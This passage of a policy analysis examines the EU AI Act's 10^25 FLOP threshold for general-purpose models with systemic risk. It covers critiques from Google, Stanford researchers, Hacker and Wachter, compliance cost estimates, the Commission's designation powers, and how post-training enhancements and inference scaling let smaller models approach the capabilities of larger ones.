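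In October, before either Stanford post appeared, Google had objected to counting users. Its paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, points out that user numbers vary over time, are unknown until after release, and are hard to count when other companies build one model into many applications. But Google's main argument was that user numbers are a poor measure of risk. Millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks, while a few decision-makers in a critical sector could cause large-scale harm with another. Malicious users will look for whatever model suits them, even if few others use it.

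Stanford's more specific measures answer some of these objections. A count of high-risk systems leaves out trivial uses, and a register would show when many applications rely on one model. Google also opposed counting high-risk applications, arguing that model developers would then fall under two sets of rules and two regulators. That objection is about administration and gives no reason to think the count is a bad measure of risk. The objection that user numbers fluctuate is a fair practical one. A model's training compute never goes down, but its user numbers can, so an impact threshold needs a rule, which Stanford's proposal lacked, for when a model leaves the stricter tier.

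The point about malicious users is harder to answer, since criminals will not register their dependence on a model. But Google conceded that the probability of harm from known risks might increase with the scale of use. If two models have the same fault and one has a thousand times as many users, the more popular one will normally do more harm. Google also replied that harmful capabilities have to be present in the first place. Both points are true, so a regulator probably needs to know what a model can do as well as how many people depend on it.

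### What the final law took from the proposal

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, which Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published on the day the Act entered into force, compares the final text with Stanford's proposal and with the position the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. For each requirement, it notes whether the text calls for disclosure or some other action, who has to comply and who receives the information. It counts 25 requirements for general-purpose AI in the Act, most of them disclosures to authorities or to companies further down the supply chain.

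Parliament's version had treated all developers of foundation models alike. Stanford's proposal and the Act both had two tiers, but Stanford wanted to put demonstrated impact first, allowing other measures if there was no satisfactory way to measure impact by 2025 or 2026. The Act uses compute by default and offers impact as an alternative, through the numbers of business users and end-users in Annex XIII. The annex omits the three measures based on high-risk systems, which would have been the easiest to get from the register.

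Bommasani and colleagues also regretted that the duties for models with systemic risk gave independent auditors no right of access and included no system through which users and other outsiders could report harm. Both measures would help regulators find out what effect a model was having, so their absence matters more if one accepts Stanford's principle.

The same comparison listed eight models above 10^25 FLOP, based on estimates from the research group Epoch. They came from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance and Inflection. The list shows that compute and use are only loosely connected. It includes both GPT-4, which many companies had built into their products, and MegaScale, which is known mainly from ByteDance's research on how to train with more than 10,000 chips.

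### Compute and impact in the California report

By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had become more cautious in their preference for impact. In the California report, they call thresholds based on impact or on tests for dangerous abilities promising, but add that both have practical problems. They judge any measure by when it becomes available, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

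Developers can estimate compute before training, and fairly authoritative methods exist for doing so. Checking the figure is harder, because an outsider needs information from whoever runs or monitors the chips. Test results are available only once the model exists, but other people may be able to reproduce them. Evidence of impact comes last, and the developer of an open model may not have it.

They nevertheless conclude that compute "should not be used alone". It doesn't reflect how people use a model, they argue, models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, take vastly different amounts of it, and better algorithms may force legislators to revise a threshold very often. They advise using compute only as an initial filter, if at all, though they think it may still be the best measure of cost, because spending and dataset sizes are difficult to compare between developers.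 Heim, who defends compute thresholds, also wants regulators to complement them with other measures, so the two positions differ little in practice.

They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents thought compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted a firmer rejection of them, but everyone who commented on the subject agreed that the thresholds have significant flaws. The final version criticises reliance on compute alone more strongly than the draft did. It also gives two examples of the flexibility that legislators should allow: Annex XIII, and the scientific panel's power to alert the Commission to models that fall outside the numerical thresholds.

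That flexibility makes the law less predictable. A legal article in JOLT Digest (2026) questions FLOP as a measure of a model's sophistication or danger, but it still favors clear criteria and warns that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The Act limits this problem by using a numerical threshold for ordinary cases. The remaining uncertainty mainly affects developers of widely used models below 10^25 FLOP.

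## Legal scholars and civil society on the models left out

Most of the companies that objected to the 10^25 threshold wanted fewer duties for model developers. Critics in universities and civil society wanted more, and they worried about the models below the threshold. They made two distinct complaints. One was that the threshold was too high and should be lowered, with compute kept as the criterion. The other was that compute is the wrong measure, so no threshold would separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

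Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, argued in 2023 that the threshold was too high. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made both complaints in a single article in 2024.

### Hacker's case for 10^24

Two days after the political deal of 8 December 2023, Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) praised the agreement as a whole but called the 10^25 threshold "too high". As far as Hacker knew, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower the figure to 10^24 by delegated act, so that the stricter tier would include GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. He argued that these models already showed systemic risks and that their developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

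The threshold left out GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which was the chatbot that most people were using. Hacker's evidence that such models were dangerous is weaker. He cited experiments in which foundation models produced hate speech and other illegal content, and he warned of malware and of help for biological and chemical terrorism. But he described no test in which GPT-3.5, Claude or Bard gave a would-be attacker help that was hard to find elsewhere. His evidence was mostly about content moderation, whereas the duties he wanted to extend deal with large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

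The final text of the Act also makes his remedy hard for the Commission to carry out on its own, because a delegated act has to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would have a good reason to lower the threshold to 10^24 operations if better algorithms let developers match the leading models with that much compute. Wanting to cover GPT-3.5 would not have been such a reason, because it was already well behind GPT-4 in December 2023. Parliament and the member states could have set the threshold at 10^24 themselves.

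Hacker's count of the models above the threshold was soon out of date, as the Stanford researchers' list of August 2024 shows. But the growth in training compute doesn't push the kind of model Hacker had in mind over the threshold, because developers have also learned to match GPT-3.5 with less compute.

### The cost of compliance at 10^24

Hacker expected the objection that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers, and answered it with an estimate from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The group's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written just before the final negotiations, supports tiers based on compute because a model's uses and effects are hard to predict, while compute is a practical indicator of risk before release. Proposals at the time ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The lowest was about 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.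 The group recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24 FLOP.

It compared the cost of compliance with the investment needed to build a model. The euro costs below are the sums of its separate items.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment | Models from this level to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% | 8 |
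| 10^25 | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% | 2 |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% | 0 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the largest compliance cost is 362,500 euros for a team of five, paid San Francisco salaries, to test the model for three months. Technical documentation and a quality management system cost another 360,000 euros, and outside evaluators about 101,000. The total less than doubles when compute rises a hundredfold, so compliance takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget.

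Several of The Future Society's assumptions raise its estimate. It counted the five testers as additions to companies' existing safety staff, allowed for some models failing their first outside evaluation, and costed Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. But it priced only evaluations, documentation and quality management, leaving out the incident reporting and cybersecurity that the final Act requires. Protecting a model from theft by criminals or foreign governments could easily cost more than employing five testers.

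The 1.34% depends heavily on what counts as investment. Of the 61 million euros, 41 million is the cost of staff for a year, which The Future Society set at half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs for every developer. Hardware and energy together come to about 19 million, and compliance would be a little over 4% of that amount. The memo also counts the full price of the chips toward a single model, although a company can reuse them for the next one. The Future Society's reason was that cloud providers often had too few chips to rent out for such a large run.

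For a company that rents its chips, compliance would cost nearly as much as the final training run, since the chips for a 10^24 run cost about one million dollars at the rental price Heim assumed. That comparison leaves out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Still, the "about 1%" figure Hacker repeated fits a company of OpenAI's size better than a start-up.

Hacker argued that everyone, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could afford the cost. For these companies, the amount in euros matters more than the percentage, and 0.8 million euros was less than 1% of Mistral's first funding round. According to The Future Society, the eight models between 10^24 and 10^25 came from Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. A threshold of 10^24 would have raised the number of covered models at the end of 2023 from two to ten, all from American or Chinese companies. The burden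 on small European developers was still hypothetical then, but it has become more real because far more companies can now carry out a training run of 10^24 operations.

### Mixtral 8x7B and duties for every model

On 11 December 2023, Mistral announced Mixtral 8x7B, a model that anyone could download. Two days later, Hacker opened his article *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, with the example of Mixtral. He noted that Mixtral was much smaller than GPT-3.5 but matched or beat it on many benchmarks. He saw it as part of a trend towards small, powerful models, which the new rules would miss.

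Mixtral consists of several "expert" networks and uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters for any one token, so only those 13 billion count in the formula for training compute. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, but one can work out how many it would have taken to reach Hacker's proposed threshold:

10^24 ÷ (6 × 1.29 × 10^10) ≈ 1.3 × 10^13 tokens

Mixtral would have needed about 13 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 operations. Meta had used 2 trillion for Llama 2, its main model of 2023, and training Mixtral on that many would have taken about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Mixtral, Hacker's best example of a model left out, was therefore very probably below his proposed threshold of 10^24 as well as the Act's 10^25.

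Mixtral fits his other proposals better. In the blog article he did not repeat the call for a delegated act, and put more weight on basic safety duties for all foundation models. Taken together, his two texts from that week contain three levels of regulation:

- For every model, developers would have to provide cybersecurity, test adversarially for dangerous or illegal outputs, and moderate content.
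- Above about 10^23 FLOP, they could no longer publish a model for download, and would have to offer it through their own servers.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, they would have the full duties for models with systemic risk.

Hacker wanted to borrow content moderation rules for generative AI from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under the DSA, users can report illegal content to a platform, which must deal with the report. Reports from approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers, get priority. Under his proposal, a charity that found a model producing incitement to violence could report it, and the developer would have to respond.

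His economic argument for duties on all models is that the law should put the work on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a thousand companies build products on a model that readily writes malware, its developer can fix the fault once; otherwise, each company has to work around it. The argument is strong for faults in the model itself but weaker for harm that depends on the product, such as a recruitment tool giving too much weight to career gaps, because the model's developer may know nothing about the tool. The argument doesn't depend on training compute, so it supports duties for all models rather than any particular threshold.

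The ban on publishing models above 10^23 FLOP was by far the most severe of Hacker's proposals. He argued that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety features, sometimes by accident. He recognised that open models counter the dominance of a few large companies, but he wanted the ban to last at least until developers could build in safeguards that stay in place. The ban would have applied to most capable open models at the time, probably including Mixtral. The Act doesn't ban even the largest models.

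### Wachter on harm from models of every size

*Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024, *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) goes further than Hacker in rejecting compute. Wachter finds the two-tier division unconvincing because many of the risks that the law calls systemic occur in all general-purpose models. Small models also show bias, make up facts, spread misinformation and create data protection problems. For example, the newspaper *Die Zeit* found that Aleph Alpha's model, which was below the threshold, produced racist and sexist text.

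The Act gives this argument some support. Wachter relies on the examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, which include harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. None of these requires a very large model. But the legal definition is in an article, which takes precedence over a recital, and it restricts systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

Wachter thought the threshold probably covered only GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, leaving out models such as GPT-3.5, Claude, Falcon and the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Developers of such models mainly have transparency duties, which Wachter compared to the response to a village well contaminated with lead. The authorities tell households about the lead but nobody has to clean the well, and each household can install a filter if it wants to.

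Wachter calls compute "unworkable" as a proxy for danger or capability. She gives three reasons besides the harms of small models. Smaller models may soon rival GPT-4. Models for images, sound and video can take huge amounts of compute without being obviously more dangerous than text models. And companies have an incentive to stay under the threshold without making their models safer, perhaps by distilling a large model into a smaller one. She accepts that compute would make more sense as a measure of environmental impact, though even there she would not ignore smaller models.

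*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, also questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for a model's risk. It treats the threshold as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a particular technology works. Compute is only the default criterion under the Act, since providers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, but most of the disagreement is about that default.

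Wachter's examples show that certain harms occur in models of every size, but not that they are equally severe in all of them. Bias may well be, since a small model learns prejudices from its training text as readily as a large one. Help with designing a pathogen or breaking into a network depends much more on a model's ability, which has tended to rise with compute. "Unworkable" is therefore a fair verdict on compute as a proxy for the harms Wachter discusses most, but compute can still be a moderately useful proxy for these other dangers.

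### Lowering a threshold that cannot work

Wachter ends the essay by recommending that the threshold be lowered to include smaller models "that have similar systemic risks". This is hard to reconcile with her criticism, because if the harms occur at every size, a lower threshold would still separate models with the same faults.

Meta's Llama 3 shows the difficulty. Meta released it in April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and used about 15 trillion tokens for each:

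6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A threshold of 10^24 would include the larger model but not the smaller one, although they were trained on much the same text and are likely to share many biases. To include both, the Commission would need a threshold below 7 × 10^23, and a model with 3 billion parameters would then raise the same problem. Wachter doesn't propose a threshold, and her argument provides no way to choose one.

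The two positions can be consistent. A critic who thinks the duties reasonable and the missed harms serious may consider compute a poor criterion and still prefer that, if the law uses it, the law err by including too many models. Wachter also would not rely on compute alone, and recommends that models enter the stricter tier if they reach a fixed number of end-users. The DSA has a similar rule, applying its strictest requirements to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Outside assessments could then identify risky models regardless of their compute or user base.

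The user count supports her argument better than the lower threshold does. It would bring in GPT-3.5, which very many people used, and leave out a small model that hardly anyone used. But as with Stanford's proposal, users can be counted only after release. That delay matters less for bias and misinformation, which tend to do damage through repeated use, than for help with a weapon.

A fixed user count would also fill a gap in Annex XIII, whose only figure is for business users. That figure, 10,000, establishes only a high reach, so Wachter overstates its effect when she writes that it leads to an assumption of systemic risk. The European Commission has said that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one, so it could conceivably set one for the number of users without a new law.

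### How far designation reaches

Defenders of the Act reply that the Commission can designate smaller models, so the models Hacker and Wachter discuss are left out only until it does. The Commission accepts that some smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also cites the power to designate smaller models, and adds that the legislators clearly meant systemic risk to include risks to fundamental rights.

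This is a good reply when a small model is unusually capable. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 operations to build a model as capable as the leading ones, the Commission could designate it without changing the threshold for everyone else. Whether the reply also works for the everyday harms on Wachter's list depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A strict reading would count a risk only if weaker models pose no risk of that kind. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks. A broad reading would count any risk from abilities that the most advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text, so bias and invented facts would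 qualify. They would prefer something like the broad reading but conclude that the law supports one in between, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally likely to invent criminal convictions for real people. On the intermediate reading, this is not a systemic risk, even if millions of people use the old model and the damage is great, because the new model is no worse. The Commission would have no proper ground for designating the old model for that fault. Hacker and colleagues argue that Annex XIII does not solve the problem, because its criteria still serve a definition built around the most advanced models. The Commission's description of systemic risk is somewhat looser, since it includes other models with an "equivalent impact", but how far that extends remains open.

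The code of practice narrows the duties further. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect. So even if the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24, the developers it brought in would spend most of their effort on these four risks. Covering the harms Wachter describes would require changing the definition or the code as well as the threshold.

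Hacker and colleagues propose separating two questions that the Act combines: which models can cause systemic risk, and which developers should have the extra duties. They agree with Wachter that smaller models can cause such risk, and give the example of image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures. They also accept that legislators may legitimately use a compute threshold, a benchmark score, a release date or company size to decide which developers have the duties. Such limits can spare small firms, make the law predictable and direct scarce enforcement staff to the most likely sources of harm. They say the law should then present the threshold as a choice about whom to regulate, without implying that the models below it are safe.

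This is the best answer to the tension in Wachter's essay. But a threshold of this kind needs a different defence, based on cost and administrative capacity, and other rules have to deal with the harms from models below it.

### Other laws and smaller developers

The Act's defenders can point to several such rules. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data in models of any size. The Act's own rules on high-risk systems cover recruitment, credit and education, whichever model a product uses. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and fundamental rights. On this view, models below 10^25 are exempt only from the Act's systemic-risk rules, and other rules already cover most of the harms that Wachter lists.

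The coverage is incomplete. Wachter points out that the Act's list of high-risk uses omits media, science, most financial services, most insurance and chatbots in general. The DSA applies to platforms and search engines, so Hacker wanted to extend parts of it to generative AI. Wachter also examined two liability laws then in preparation and found that both largely ignored non-material harm. The Commission withdrew one of them, the proposed AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Victims may also never learn that an AI system showed them a higher price or hid a job advertisement from them. The reply therefore works well for a biased recruitment tool but is much weaker for a chatbot that invents facts about a private person.

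The other common reply is that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers. Civil society organisations answered a similar argument in 2025, in interviews about simplifying the Act. They said that a small company's AI system can threaten fundamental rights as much as a large company's. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, agreed, arguing that a face-recognition tool is no less discriminatory because its provider has fewer than 250 employees. They recommended keeping the same standards for small firms and helping them comply through free advice, document templates and subsidised testing. The same approach could ease the burden of a lower compute threshold, although the help would need funding.

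### Hacker's position in 2025

That study shows what happened to Hacker's call for a threshold of 10^24. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it with support from the German AI Association, an industry body. Costas led 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, and a workshop followed. Hacker and Kilian wrote the legal proposals, taking simplification to mean clearer rules without weaker protection.

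They proposed no change to the 10^25 threshold. They wrote that a larger reform of the rules for model developers appeared "unlikely at this stage" and referred readers who wanted one to the paper on systemic risk. Political circumstances had changed a good deal since 2023. The Commission was trying to reduce the burden of its digital laws, and companies were asking it to raise the threshold. Hacker had stopped asking for a lower threshold, but he had not said that 10^25 was right, and in the paper with Edwards and Kasirzadeh he still criticised the definition behind it.

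The study proposes that developers of general-purpose models, whatever the model's size or training compute, should have to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on them, unless the developers prohibit such uses. They would have to supply technical documentation, describe the training data well enough for others to check for bias, disclose known limitations and give reasonable access for testing. At present, a small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool under the Act but has little power to obtain this information. The proposal follows from Hacker's 2023 argument that the developer can often deal with a fault most cheaply.

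His recommendations on open models changed more. In 2023 he wanted to forbid developers from publishing models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 2025 study describes open models as crucial infrastructure for smaller companies and does not propose such a ban. It proposes instead that larger companies that publish models disclose their energy use and give the companies that build on them the information they need to comply with the law.

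## Research on improving models after training

Wachter expected smaller models to rival GPT-4 soon. One way for a model below the threshold to catch up is through improvements made after its main training run. Its developer can fine-tune it, connect it to a search engine or let it work longer on each answer, while barely increasing the total number of training operations. An estimate of how much such techniques improve models appeared in December 2023, the month of the political deal on the Act.

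Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call these techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser that the model learns to use;
- prompting, for example putting solved examples in the question or asking the model to reason step by step;
- scaffolding that splits up a task and passes information between several copies of the model;
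- solution choice, in which the model writes many answers and some procedure picks one;
- data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, including answers written by a stronger model.

### Converting improvements into training compute

Researchers test enhancements on different benchmarks, and five extra points on a maths exam can't be compared directly with five on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with C operations scores 40% without an enhancement and 55% with it, they ask how many operations, C′, it would have taken to reach 55% through training alone. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

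"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses results from published papers, not new experiments. For most enhancements, it gives only a lower bound on the increase in training compute that would improve performance as much. In one of the published papers, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This did better than the 175-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned to solve the problems without a verifier. Training the larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

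Some of their other estimates are:

| Enhancement | Gain in equivalent training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts and maths | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
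| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on maths | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Compute isn't the only resource needed, though. One improved verifier required human judgements on 800,000 reasoning steps, which would have taken thousands of hours.

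Take a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Its developer spends another 1% on fine-tuning and obtains a fivefold gain:

Training compute: 4 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^22 ≈ 4.04 × 10^24 FLOP

Equivalent training compute: 5 × (4 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

On these tests, the model now performs like one trained with twice the threshold compute, yet the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. The Act counts fine-tuning done before deployment, but here that fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the total compute.

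One real comparison in the survey is between models on opposite sides of the European threshold. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, though OpenAI has confirmed neither figure. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 when researchers gave GPT-4 only a few worked examples but ran GPT-3.5 inside LATS, which has the model write several programs, test them and reflect on the failures. Hacker wanted the stricter tier to include GPT-3.5, and this result supports his position better than the examples of hate speech he cited, although solving short programming problems is very different from carrying out a cyberattack.

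### Limits of the conversion

If an enhancement improves a model's score on one test as much as five times the training compute would, the model still isn't as good overall as one trained with that much compute. More training tends to improve many abilities at once, while many enhancements improve only a few. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

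A very high ratio can also mean that extra training compute would have helped little. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, had a ratio of more than 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but showed no gain on many standard language tests. The ratio for following instructions is so high because making a model larger is a poor way to teach it that skill. The ratio has no meaning for some agent tasks, such as running code or browsing the web, because a bare language model can't do them at any size.

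Some of the estimates may be too high, because researchers tend to publish tests on which their method does well, and some of the large models in the comparisons were poorly trained for their size. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning using newer models, they got a smaller figure. They have little confidence in the individual estimates but think the estimates together show that inexpensive enhancements can improve a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by 10 to 100.

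The gains from different enhancements also don't simply multiply. If a search tool improves a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, and step-by-step reasoning as much as a 9-fold increase, the two together may not match a 180-fold increase, since they may correct some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too few studies of combinations to measure them. When they estimated the joint effect of fine-tuning and majority voting on Minerva, Google's mathematics model, their formula gave a factor of 1.2 million on one test. They admit that some of these figures seem implausibly high. A regulator therefore can't multiply a model's training compute by a standard factor for each enhancement and compare the result with 10^25.

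### Spending more computation on each answer

Two of the enhancements in the table, step-by-step prompts and LATS, need no extra training but greatly increase inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (July 2023), Villalobos and Atkinson had found that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can achieve similar performance by generating many answers and filtering them, which takes about 30 times as much inference compute.

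Other techniques trade inference compute for training compute at different rates. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training compute. Combining techniques can save two or three, and tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing programs that have automatic tests, allow larger savings.

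Extra inference is cheap for one person and expensive for a whole service. An answer of 1,000 tokens from GPT-3 takes about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 1,000 = 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took nearly a billion times as much compute as answering one question with it. Someone with a single important question could afford to use 30 or even 1,000 times the usual compute on it, but a company answering hundreds of millions of questions a day could not afford to do so for each one. Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that more capable versions of public models probably existed but were too expensive to offer widely. This matters for misuse because a person seeking help with a weapon may need only a few very good answers.

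### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed a few months later. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that led to good answers. Users had already been prompting earlier models to reason step by step, but these models learn to do it at length and to use much more computation when answering.

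According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a very small amount of training can introduce this ability and improve performance considerably. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports a tenfold compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics. If that gain applied to the example above, the model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25.

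Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew the most dramatic conclusion. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested that each order of magnitude of inference might be worth about 0.7 of an order of magnitude of initial training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 10,000 times the normal inference would then have an effective exponent of

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

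so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27. In this early version Ord wrote that such gains threatened "to break this entire approach" of training thresholds.

By October, Ord was more cautious. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the paper, keeps the example but says that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds and doesn't necessarily mean that legislators should abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models are still likely to be among them. With many techniques, more inference eventually stops bringing improvement until researchers find a better method.

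Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public test results from August 2026 supports the later version. It compares the best scores that models at each level of training compute reach with different amounts of inference. More inference raises scores at first, but the gains shrink and eventually stop, and models with more training compute score higher with the same amount of inference. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of output, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would agree with Ord's 0.7, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Smaller models also usually need fewer operations per token, so the difference in inference compute may be smaller still.

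At either rate, a model could plausibly gain one order of magnitude of effective training compute. Gaining three orders, as in Ord's example, would require the exchange to continue well beyond the point where the curves for most models flatten. But the evidence is thin. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, the tests mainly cover science and mathematics, and the comparison doesn't control for the models' release dates. It also leaves out repeated sampling, one of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson studied. Newer models can also generally use more tokens before their curves flatten. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and so has a particular interest in whether thresholds work.

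The gain from thinking longer also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and both are below the European threshold. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model works as an agent.

### Inference before and after release

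Extra inference counts toward the threshold if it takes place during training, as when the developer uses it to produce training data. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Ord points out that a company can therefore cross the threshold by scaling up inference during training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training, far more than the 1% that was typical in Davidson and colleagues' survey. As developers use more compute at this stage, more of the compute behind a model's improvement is included in the training total.

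However, the Commission does not require developers to count the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train the larger "parent" model used in distillation. If a company trains a small model on private answers from a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, it counts the computation used to generate the answers and train the small model, but not the 10^26 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues' survey includes such a case, the 13-billion-parameter model Orca, which was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT in many areas.

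Inference after release doesn't count toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators take it into account. Adding all of it to the training total would not work, because a popular chatbot would build up an enormous count by answering easy questions. Capability depends on how much computation goes into a single task, which the user often decides. Ord objects that a threshold of this kind would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

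*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the literature since Sara Hooker's 2024 essay against compute thresholds. It finds an emerging view that a training threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine first but needs to be paired with separate rules for inference.

### Larger models, lower thresholds and better tests

Defenders of the threshold can reply that enhancements also improve the models above it. Suppose one model was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a competitor's with 3 × 10^25. If the same technique gives both a fivefold gain, the smaller performs like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, so the ratio between them is unchanged. The gap may grow, since larger models often benefit more. Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and the small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

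This is a good reply under the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. If all models improve equally, a smaller model gets no closer to the most advanced. But the reply doesn't help if a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if the best models can do much more. Some techniques also narrow the gap. Distillation, for example, mostly helps weaker models because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

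Legislators could also build in a margin by setting a lower threshold. To allow for a fivefold gain, they would set it at 2 × 10^24, a fifth of 10^25. A twentyfold gain would require 5 × 10^23, low enough to include the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A thousandfold gain, as in Ord's example, would require 10^22, a tenth of the level at which the Commission normally begins to treat a text-generating model as general-purpose. A margin is therefore practical for modest gains but not for the largest ones people have suggested. Ord also mentions the possibility of a second, lower threshold for models that have been prepared to use a lot of inference, but notes that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

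The reply that best fits the Act is that evaluators can test models with enhancements in place. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available enhancements and treating the result as a minimum, because someone may find a better technique later. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, a model passed a task if it succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and it reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks. Ord notes that the code of practice for the AI Act requires developers to take inference compute into account.

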